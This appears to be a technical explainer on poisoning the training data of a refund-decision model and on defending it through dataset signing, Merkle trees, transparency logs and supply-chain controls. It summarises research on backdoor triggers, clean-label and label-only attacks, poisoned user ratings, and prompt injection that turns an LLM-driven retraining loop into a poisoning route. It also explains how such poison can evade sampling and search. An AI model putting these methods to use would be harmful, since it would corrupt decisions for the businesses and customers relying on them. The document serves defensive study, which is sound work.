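An insider may have write access at every step and can often change a claim's text and label together, whereas a customer normally controls only the text and a labeller controls only the label. An insider who edits the filter can do damage without adding a record, for example by dropping every honest claim of one kind.

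Labels are the hardest part of the loop to get right. If 13% of 100,000 monthly claims go to staff, the other 87,000 have no human answer. The shop can leave those claims out of the training data, or it can treat the model's own answer as correct unless somebody objects. The second option provides far more data, but it lets the model's uncorrected mistakes become training labels.

### What a poisoner can aim for

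Some poisoners want to make the model so unreliable that the shop has to withdraw it. Some want to change how it decides one kind of claim, such as claims for broken glassware without a photograph. Others want to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally unless a claim contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the test claims are unlikely to contain the trigger.

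Poisoned records also differ in whether their labels are wrong. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a "dirty-label" attack and assumes that an outside data supplier can insert a trigger into 3% of records and change their labels. A reviewer who compares each text with its label could notice the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, a careful reviewer would accept every label. The attacker might file honest claims that all contain the same unusual phrase, hoping that the model will learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a good claim. This should take more records than a dirty-label attack, because the merits of each claim already explain its label.

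An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing only the labels. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a model to identify vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings, then relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The retrained model misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

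The attack made only 48 changes, but they affected roughly a quarter of the 182 or so truck recordings the model had to learn from. The unchanged accuracy is odd, since misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points. Either the original model already mistook most trucks for something other than cars, or the poisoned one improved on other recordings. The general point still holds for the shop. If glassware accounts for 1% of claims, a model that gets every glassware claim wrong loses at most one point of overall accuracy.

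An attacker may care about only one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who changes labels in the training data so that the model approves his loan. The paper studies linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, and in the most vulnerable case the attack required changing about 3% of the labels on average. That would be 30,000 changes in a million records, but backdoors can require far fewer.

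### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

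The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text.

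Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw text model into a finished product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that persisted through three later stages of training and succeeded more often in larger models. However, the poisoning rate was 0.1%, several hundred times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to create a backdoor that survives later training.

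The figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't transfer directly to the refund model either. Pretraining teaches a blank model to continue text, while retraining adjusts a working model that chooses among a few answers. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, whereas a refund record gives the model only one label to learn from. The attacker in the study also wrote whole documents, while a customer normally can't write the label. Some of these differences could raise the number of records needed, and others could lower it.

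### How many records fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is closer to what the shop does. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data again made little difference.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect requests related to biological harm. This is the closest match to a decision model. They poisoned its training data with harmful requests that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless". With 32 such records, nearly every harmful request containing the trigger got past the classifier, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. On an internal Anthropic classifier, 32 records let 67 of 100 requests through and 128 let all 100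 through, though each result came from a single training run.

Other fine-tuning studies found different numbers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to answer "sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger, and *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent to make hidden calls to a tool.

| Study | Poisoned records needed | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | About 32 | About 8,000 to 33,000 |
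| *The 'Sure' Trap* | 20 to 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| *SilentCall* | Usually about 1,000, never below 750 | 795 to 3,181 clean records, plus the poisoned ones |

In *SilentCall*, 750 poisoned records failed even when they made up 49% of the data. So 250 isn't a universal threshold, and the number needed depends heavily on the model and the behaviour. Changing one answer in a classifier seems to be among the easier goals. None of these fine-tuning experiments used a million records, so the shop can't be sure that 32 would still be enough.

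#### Clean records can strengthen a backdoor

The shop's own honest claims can strengthen the effect of a supplier's bad ones instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed how clean records can do this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the retrained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

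Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears with the task, so the model can't tell which one goes with the hidden trait. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, so the model can link the trait to the name.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the classifier classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised that share to 60.5%.

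A supplier's batch could therefore look harmless in a trial run and become dangerous once the shop mixes it with its own claims. But the effect only appears above a minimum number of poisoned records, and the German experiment used far more than the 32 in Bowers and colleagues' study.

### Ratings from users

If the shop asks customers whether a decision was fair and uses their replies as labels, customers can influence the label as well as the text. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that human feedback often comes from ordinary users of a model, which lets attackers submit poisoned feedback.

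In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by a user who can only send prompts and rate the replies. The attacker gets the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a positive rating when it chooses the false one. The developer later trains the model on all users' ratings, including the attacker's.

In one experiment, 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000 raised how often a model chose a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 65%. In another, on false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. Both experiments used questions with two possible answers. When the model had to write its own answer, it usually didn't repeat the false claims. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it repeated them only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits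 appeared more often, in 60% of the model's solutions.

The size of the effect also depends on the training method. Most of these results come from a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. With a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, but it is much weaker than 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also used pairs and poisoned 10% of them. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but that preference only partly affected what they wrote.

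A typed decision model only ranks the available answers, so it resembles the two-option tests more than the open ones. The low rates for written answers are therefore little reassurance to the shop. However, Hillel and colleagues worked with seven-billion-parameter models, and a commercial vendor may filter ratings in ways they couldn't test.

### How an outsider's text becomes a training record

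*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a working retraining loop. It describes an attack on Rapid Response, a method for updating classifiers that detect jailbreaks. When someone notices that a jailbreak got past the classifier, an LLM writes several variants of it. The developer then retrains the classifier with the variants labelled "unsafe". Huang and colleagues say that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in production.

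The attacker submits a jailbreak containing a prompt injection aimed at the LLM that writes the variants. That LLM produces texts of the attacker's choosing, and the pipeline automatically labels them "unsafe". Each jailbreak leads to about three training records, so 18 jailbreaks are enough to poison roughly 1% of a training set of 6,000 records.

With that 1%, the retrained classifier flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law in one test and every harmless question in JSON format in another. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none of either. An attacker could use this to block one subject or one competitor's customers without much effect on other traffic.

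Huang and colleagues also made the classifier miss harmful requests, even though every poisoned record was labelled "unsafe". They took harmless texts about some subject, removed every mention of it, and got the remaining text into the training set as unsafe examples. The classifier then saw the subject only in safe texts and learned to treat it as a sign of safety. Adding a reference to the subject got up to 96% of harmful requests past the classifier. The poisoned records never mentioned the subject, so searching for it would not have found them. The attack also worked when the researchers put the records directly into the training data, so it doesn't depend on the LLM that writes variants.

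A customer may therefore be able to poison a refund model without getting a single wrongful approval. Even if staff reject every claim, the customer still writes the text of the records labelled "reject". Nobody has shown that this works for refund claims, and the attacker would need to submit claims that resemble honest ones but still get rejected.

Two defences helped. A detector that read each jailbreak before the variant stage missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Replacing the LLM with one trained to resist prompt injection reduced false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. Both tests used fixed injections, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapts to do better.

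### Injected decisions that nobody corrects

A successful prompt injection can also poison the next model without any attack on the retraining pipeline. Suppose a customer adds a phrase to a dishonest claim that gets the model to approve it, and the shop pays. The customer doesn't complain, so the log records an uncontested approval. If the shop takes the lack of a complaint as a sign that the decision was correct, the claim enters the training data with the injected phrase in it and the label "approve".

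Malware detectors can also be retrained on mislabeled files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates malicious files built to evade detection. Another classifier labels them for the next training set, and any malicious files it misses enter the data as harmless.

Whether the refund model learns the phrase depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Suppose an attacker and his accomplices file 1,250 dishonest claims with the same phrase, and 20% pass the gate. The shop pays those 250 claims at $40 each, for a total of $10,000. Staff review the other 1,000 and, if they judge them correctly, reject them. The full set of 1,250 then has four rejections for every approval, so a model trained on all of it would probably learn to associate the phrase with rejection.

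Filtering the records could reverse that. If the shop drops every claim that staff had to settle, because such claims seem ambiguous, it removes the 1,000 rejections and keeps the 250 wrongful approvals. An injection that succeeds more often also leaves fewer counterexamples. At a 90% success rate, 250 wrongful approvals would come with only about 28 rejections.

Bowers and colleagues found evidence that counterexamples help. When they added correctly labelled records containing altered copies of the trigger, the number of poisoned records needed to create the backdoor rose from 32 to 256. But an insider might add such records on purpose, because they also make the backdoor more precise and harder for testers to notice.

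The studies above test parts of this path, but none follows an injected decision through the retraining of a decision API. The shop can still cheaply keep injected approvals out of its training data by using an approval as a label only if a person or an independent outcome, such as a warehouse inspection of the returned vase, has confirmed it. If staff check a random 1% of automatic approvals, they would confirm or correct about 870 claims a month for roughly $2,200.

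### What random inspection finds

Checking a sample of the finished training set is much less effective against a small number of bad records. In a million records, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.025%. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is about

(1 − 0.00025)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

so the inspection would miss them all 78% of the time.

| Poisoned records in a million | Chance that a sample of 1,000 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
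|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | 89,000 |
| 250 | 78% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |

Inspecting 12,000 records at five minutes each takes 1,000 hours and costs $30,000. The inspector also has to recognise the poisoned records. If he recognises only half of them, the chance that he finds none in a sample of 1,000 rises from 78% to 88%. If every label is correct, he may have no reason to object to any single record.

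Searching all million records for unusual repeated phrases would be more useful, because 250 copies of one phrase can stand out even when no single record does. The search would work less well if the trigger were a topic rather than a phrase, and it would not work at all against Huang and colleagues' method, which leaves the trigger out of the records.

The shop could also have a model read every record. At Jev's price, a million records of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42. If the model had the same 3.8% false alarm rate as Huang and colleagues' detector, it would send about 38,000 honest records to staff, and checking them would cost $95,000. The planted phrases that fooled the first model might also fool this one.

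## How signing a training dataset works

Signing a training dataset makes any later change detectable, even a change to a single label. It does not reveal records that were poisoned before the signing, because the signature covers the data as it stood at that moment. Inspecting a sample will usually miss those records too if there are only a few hundred in a million.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

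A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the shop can treat two datasets with the same hash as identical.

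A hash alone doesn't stop an intruder who can write to the shop's storage. After changing a label, he can compute the new hash and overwrite the old one.

A signature prevents this with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key. The owner's program computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a new signature.

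The training program has to get the public key from somewhere an intruder can't write to. If the dataset, the signature and the public key are all in one folder, an intruder who can write to it can replace all three.

### Freezing the dataset and hashing each record

The shop first makes a read-only copy of the records it wants to train on. The copy should include everything the model will read, such as the photographs themselves rather than links to them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, explains that some image collections consist of web links, and that whoever buys the expired domains among them controls what the next user downloads. Buying enough domains to poison such a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60.

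A program then hashes each record together with its label. Dahme, whose relabelled truck recordings misled a vehicle classifier, proposes this formula:

record hash = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the recording, hash of its processed form)

The hash has to cover the label, because his main attack changed only the label. At the refund endpoint, the hash would also cover the claim number, the customer's message, the photographs and the order record.

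The program must also mark where each field ends. Without separators, claim 12 with an order quantity of 34 and claim 123 with a quantity of 4 both begin with "1234". It must write every record in the same format, because a stray space changes the hash just as much as a false label does.

### From a million hashes to one

The simplest way to combine the hashes is a manifest, a list of every record's identifier and hash. For a million records, the hashes alone take up 32 MB. The shop can hash the manifest and sign the result.

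A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. With four claims, whose record hashes are A, B, C and D, the program computes

AB = SHA-256(A, B)

CD = SHA-256(C, D)

root = SHA-256(AB, CD)

If someone changes the label of the first claim from "reject" to "approve", A changes, which changes AB and the root but not CD.

The tree also makes it cheap to prove that one record belongs to the dataset. To prove this for the third claim, the shop gives an auditor that claim, its position, D and AB. The auditor hashes the claim to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed root. He needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. For a million records:

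2^20 = 1,048,576, so 20 levels are enough

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Changing one label in that dataset changes the record's hash and one hash on each level up to the root, for a total of 21 out of about two million.

The 640-byte proof is mainly useful to outsiders. A data supplier could use it to show that a disputed claim was in the batch it delivered, without revealing its other claims. But the proof contains the hash of a neighbouring claim, so an auditor who already knew that claim's text could work out its label by trying the three possible labels until one produced the same hash. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

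### Signing the root and logging it

The signature should cover a short statement that contains the root, the number of records, a version number, the date and the version of the filter program. The version number prevents attackers from replaying old datasets, as it does for the shop's signed rule sets.

The shop then records the signed statement in an append-only log, where a program can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. A transparency log is an append-only log that outsiders can check. It is usually a Merkle tree itself, so altering an old entry changes the log's root, and anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change.

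Suppose a thief uses the shop's key to sign a poisoned version of the same dataset. If the training program accepts only logged signatures, the thief has to log his version too. Both versions will then pass the check, because a log can contain two entries signed in the same name. Google therefore overstates the protection when it claims, in its announcement of a library for signing models, that a public log rules out giving different users different models. Somebody has to watch the log for the second entry. The shop could run a program that raises an alert whenever an entry signed in its name appears that its own pipeline didn't create.

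### Checking before training

Before each training run, the program checks that the signature is valid, that it comes from the expected signer, that the version is the one the shop intends to use, and that the log contains it. It then hashes all the records again and compares the root and the record count with those in the signed statement.

If anything differs, training must not start. The NSA guidance says to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. The audit can be quick if the shop has kept the old record hashes, because comparing them with the new ones shows which records differ. The cause may be harmless, such as a script that reformatted the dates, but a program that only prints a warning and continues will train on the altered records whatever the cause.

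The program should also train on the same copy it checked. If it reads the files once for the check and again later for training, an intruder can change them in between.

### Signing files, records or the whole set

The shop has several options for what the signature covers.

| What the shop signs | If one label changes | If someone deletes records | What proves that one record belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
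| One file with all records | The check fails but doesn't show where | The check fails | The whole file |
| Each record separately | That record's check fails | Every remaining signature is still valid | The record and its signature |
| A manifest of record hashes | The check fails and shows which record | The check fails | The record and the 32 MB manifest |
| A Merkle root | The check fails, and the stored hashes show which record | The check fails | The record and 640 bytes |

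Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes similar trade-offs for model files. Signing everything as one block means signing and distributing all of it again after a small edit, while signing each file separately lets someone combine genuine files that don't belong together.

The second problem is worse with training records, because if the shop had signed only individual records, an intruder could delete the staff's rejections of an injected phrase and keep the wrongful approvals without forging anything.

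### Which key to use

| Key | Who can sign after a theft | What the training program must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key without a certificate | Anyone with a copy, until the shop replaces the key everywhere | The public key | The shop has to guard one secret for years |
| Company certificate | Anyone with a copy of the private key, until the company revokes the certificate | The company's root certificate | The company has to issue and revoke certificates |
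| Short-lived key through Sigstore | Anyone who can log in as the signer | The signer's identity and login provider | Signing depends on outside login and certificate services |

A company certificate links a public key to a named person or program, and the company's certificate authority signs the certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes such a system. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and users check the signatures with its public certificate.

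Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models, and the same steps would work for a dataset:

1. The signing program creates a new key pair and logs in through an identity provider, which confirms which employee or program is signing.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
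3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.

The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

This prevents someone from copying a key and using it for years, but an intruder who takes over the employee's account or the build system can still get a new certificate in the victim's name. The training program also has to check that the signature belongs to a particular identity, because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid Sigstore signature.

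The public log would also show which employee or program signs the shop's datasets and when, though not the data itself. A company that wants to keep this information private can run its own instance of the log. Sigstore has redesigned Rekor to lower its operating costs, which should make that easier. A company certificate with the private key in a hardware module is probably simpler for one small shop. The public log would be more useful to a supplier that sells data to many customers.

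### Who signs

A signature reveals only changes made after it, so it matters how early in the pipeline someone signs. Dahme has each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision.

| Signer at the refund endpoint | What the signature covers | What it lets the shop detect |
|---|---|---|
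| Website program | The claim as it arrived | Later edits to the message or photographs |
| Labeller | The claim's hash and the chosen label | Later changes to the label |
| Reviewer | A batch of labels, including corrections | Labels added after the review |
| Pipeline | The filtered dataset and the filter's version | Any change before training |

Both the labellers and the pipeline need to sign the data, and the pipeline has to verify the labellers' signatures before it adds its own. If only the pipeline signs, an insider can change a label in the database before the pipeline signs it. The labellers' signatures expose that change, but on their own they don't stop the insider from deleting decisions he finds inconvenient.

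The labelling tool can prompt each labeller for a single signature on the root of the day's decisions, so they don't need to sign every claim by hand. At five minutes a claim, that signature covers about 96 decisions in a working day.

A shared platform can sign files later still, when they are uploaded. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) suggests that model hubs do this automatically and control who may sign for each organisation. This is convenient, but the signature can't show what happened to a file before the upload.

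Some designs merge the signatures of several approvers into one. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes this for hospitals, where a review board and a data governance committee may both have to approve a dataset. With four signers, the shop can store the signatures separately.

### Additions, corrections and deletions

The refund dataset grows every month. If the shop builds a separate tree for each month, it can combine the monthly roots into one dataset root. To add a month, the shop then builds one new tree and computes a few hashes at the top, and the older trees don't change.

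The NSA guidance recommends storing a corrected item as a new entry with a description of the change, and leaving the old entry in place. The training program then needs a rule about which entry to use. Without one, it might train on a claim twice, once with the wrong label and once with the right one.

Deletion conflicts with an append-only record. According to the guidance, an organisation may have to delete old material that is no longer relevant. A customer's request to erase her claim is a harder case, because the claim may be recent and useful. The shop can handle both cases by logging only roots and keeping the claims elsewhere. To erase a claim, it deletes the text, the photographs and the random number, and keeps only the record hash. It then signs a new version of the dataset without the claim.

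Anyone can still verify the rest of the old version, because the remaining hash fills the gap in the tree. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses about the claim against that hash. Whether the shop may legally keep even the hash depends on the privacy law that applies. Erasing the claim also doesn't remove what an already trained model learned from it.

An insider could disguise an attack as a series of deletion requests, so each deletion needs a signed reason from an authorised person. Updating a Merkle tree takes trivial computation: replacing 1,000 records with deletion markers means recomputing at most about 21,000 hashes. Changes take more computation in more elaborate systems. *ZKPROV*, which supports private proofs about training data, requires regenerating the dataset's cryptographic commitments after any change unless it adopts an updatable scheme.

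### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The shop can use an existing file format to sign its dataset. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a whole folder of files. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter or repackage the data.

The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a manifest of each file's path and hash, written as a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording how software was made. An envelope around it holds the signature. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what the recipient needs to verify the signature, such as a public key, a chain of certificates or a log entry. All the kinds of key in the table above use the same layers. When Red Hat deleted one configuration file from a signed model, the check failed.

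The project's announcements differ on whether the format covers datasets. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) named dataset signatures as a next step. The June introduction lists datasets among the files a signature can cover. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed recording models, datasets and related files in a single manifest.

The accounts are compatible because the manifest can list any file, including one full of refund claims, but still lacks features specific to datasets. The format hashes whole files, so if all million claims are in one file, a changed label makes the check fail without showing which claim changed. The June introduction also leaves fields for the sources of training data to future work, so the manifest has no standard place to state who labelled the claims.

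The shop can work around the first gap by saving its record hashes and Merkle root in another file and signing the folder that contains both. The training program would have to check the claims against those hashes itself. Sharif has posted an internet draft with the IETF that covers signed statements about training data, but it is only a proposal.

### What verification costs

Hashing very large files takes long enough to matter. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 GB. At that speed, hashing the text of a million refund claims, roughly 4 GB, would take about 12 seconds. Adding a one-megabyte photograph to each claim would increase the time to about 50 minutes, although the shop could reduce it by dividing the work among several processors.

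The time authentication takes matters more when a program verifies data continuously during training. Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) and checks records as they arrive in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with signing software that runs on an ordinary processor, using 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts from 16 sources. The table shows authentication time as a share of the time spent loading and preparing data in batches of 32.

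| Dataset | Ordinary processor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR10) | 41% | 13% |
| Texts (HellaSwag) | 76% | 5% |

The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for texts. Part of that gain comes from loading and transforming the data on the GPU rather than from faster hashing. The paper's figure of 180 times applies only to the most time-critical phase. Raising the number of sources from 1 to 128 added 15% to the authentication time.

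Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds the record hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the program can shuffle the records for training and still get the right total. It can also add or remove a record with one addition or subtraction, and keep a separate total for each supplier.

Sentry's totals wrap around at 65,536, so adding 65,536 copies of one record to the dataset leaves the total unchanged. Signing the number of records, or including a unique identifier in each hash, fixes this weakness.

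Two details of the design matter more for the refund endpoint. Gan and Ghodsi compute each digest from the raw data and store the label next to it. As they describe it, someone could change the label without changing the digest, so the 48 altered labels in Dahme's attack would have passed the check. The program also compares the total with the signature only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on any altered records. If the check failed, the shop would have to discard the model. For a dataset the size of the shop's, checking all the data before training is safer and still takes little compute.

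### A signed pipeline against a label attack

Dahme pairs his attack with a defence that follows most of the steps above. His program builds a Merkle tree whose record hashes include the labels, and the trainer stops if the root doesn't match. It stopped when he gave it a poisoned manifest, as any correct implementation would. The test therefore shows that the program works, but it doesn't show how the program would perform against an attacker who has a signing key. He reports no running times.

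He also compares signing with other controls. Reporting results separately for each class reveals the label attack but not a backdoor, while signing files at every stage reveals both. He concludes that cryptographic controls are the only reliable defences. This comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because the per-class results also revealed the label attack. The attacker he describes may also be the labelling company, which could sign its own false labels.

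His numbers also warrant some caution. At the highest poisoning rate, he reports relabelling 192 trucks, but the training set contained only about 182.

### Official guidance and quantum-resistant signatures

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (May 2025) announced guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends signing data and revisions, keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from, and using certificates from trusted authorities. These recommendations cover fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as original training data, so they would apply to the refund claims.

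The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned records. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues make that advice look weaker.

The Australian Signals Directorate's later *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) covers the whole AI supply chain and refers readers to the joint data guidance for more on protecting data. An expanded version came out in March 2026, and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan joined it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Co-seal changes* (2026). When the NSA published new advice on basic network security later that year, ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) still pointed to the 2025 document for data provenance and digital signatures.

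That document also tells organisations to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key in the common elliptic-curve schemes and forge signatures. SHA-256 would be much harder to break, so the Merkle tree could stay as it is. Because the history of a model may matter for a decade or more, Dahme signs with ML-DSA-65, which the US standards body NIST approved in 2024.

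The danger is less urgent for the refund endpoint. A forgery made in 2036 can't change a model that the shop trained in 2026, although it could mislead someone investigating that model's history. An old log entry would help the investigator if outsiders had kept copies of the log's earlier roots, because the forger couldn't make those roots include his version.

Switching to ML-DSA-65 adds little storage if the shop signs only the root. Each signature takes up about 3.3 KB, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Signing a million records separately would add about 3.3 GB, almost as much as the text of the claims.

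Signing tools lag behind the advice. In *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that most of Sigstore still defaults to an elliptic-curve scheme. It helped make the algorithm selectable and implemented ML-DSA and another quantum-resistant scheme so they could be added later.

Letting users choose an algorithm also creates a risk. Some libraries for login tokens used to read the algorithm's name from the token and accept tokens that named "none", so anyone could forge a token. Sigstore reads the algorithm from the operator's configuration instead. The shop's training program should do the same and reject any dataset signed with an algorithm that isn't on its own list.

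## What a valid signature does not prove

A training program can verify a dataset's signature, signer, version and log entry and still train a bad model. People may take the signature to mean any of four things, but it supports only some of them.

| Claim | Does a valid signature support it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the data since signing | Yes |
| A known party signed it | Only while nobody else can use that party's key |
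| The records and labels are correct | No |
| This model learned from that data | No |

Suppose a labeller at the shop takes a bribe and marks 32 dishonest claims, all containing the same odd phrase, as "approve". He signs his day's decisions as usual, the pipeline verifies his signature and adds its own, and the training program accepts the dataset. In Bowers and colleagues' experiments, about that many records were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier. The signatures help only afterwards, by identifying who chose those labels and which of his other decisions need review.

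### Malicious software with valid signatures

Software publishers also sign statements about where their products come from, and attackers got around two such systems in 2026. On 11 May, someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the open-source project TanStack on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages contained credential-stealing malware, according to GitLab's advisory. They also carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about how and where a build system made them.

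SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post from the project that maintains a standard for such attestations, explains the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's automated workflows ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files. They read its login token from memory, and the attacker used the token to sign through Sigstore and publish the packages.

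The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and build service, because the attacker's code ran inside the genuine pipeline. A user who checked that the packages came from the expected builder would have accepted them. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from other publishers. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

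Whether a stricter build system would have stopped the attack depends on what the packages' certification required. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, wrote that the packages carried attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's attestations reach only Level 2. Level 3 requires that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another uses, and that build steps cannot reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the attack plainly broke both requirements.

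Level 3 would probably not have helped in a second case three weeks later. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account to push malicious code without review. Red Hat's own pipeline then produced at least 32 infected packages with valid attestations, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Even a perfectly isolated builder would have built that code. Users could have rejected the packages if they had also required signed evidence that someone reviewed the source.

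The shop's dataset pipeline has the same weakness. An intruder who gets code to run inside the filtering job can alter the dataset before the program computes the Merkle root, and the pipeline will sign the result. Even the labellers' signatures wouldn't show that the intruder had dropped some of their decisions.

SLSA recommends that independent parties build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. The shop could adapt this check cheaply by running its filter a second time from the labellers' signed records, on a machine that shares no cache or credentials with the first. If the filter involves no randomness, the two Merkle roots should match. Comparing them would reveal tampering on one machine, but not a bad filter that both machines run.

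### Stolen keys, old datasets and warnings

If a thief copies the shop's signing key, replacing the key stops new forgeries but leaves the existing signatures in doubt. Suppose the theft happened on 3 March and the shop discovers it on 20 June. The shop can still rely on datasets that the transparency log recorded before 3 March. It has to check each later dataset against the labellers' own signatures and retrain any model whose dataset fails. If it can't date the theft, it has to use the last day it knows the key was safe as the cutoff.

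An intruder doesn't need the key to replay an old dataset. Suppose version 7 contained 250 wrongful approvals with an injected phrase, and the shop removed them in version 8. If the intruder puts version 7 back in storage, its signature and log entry are both still genuine.

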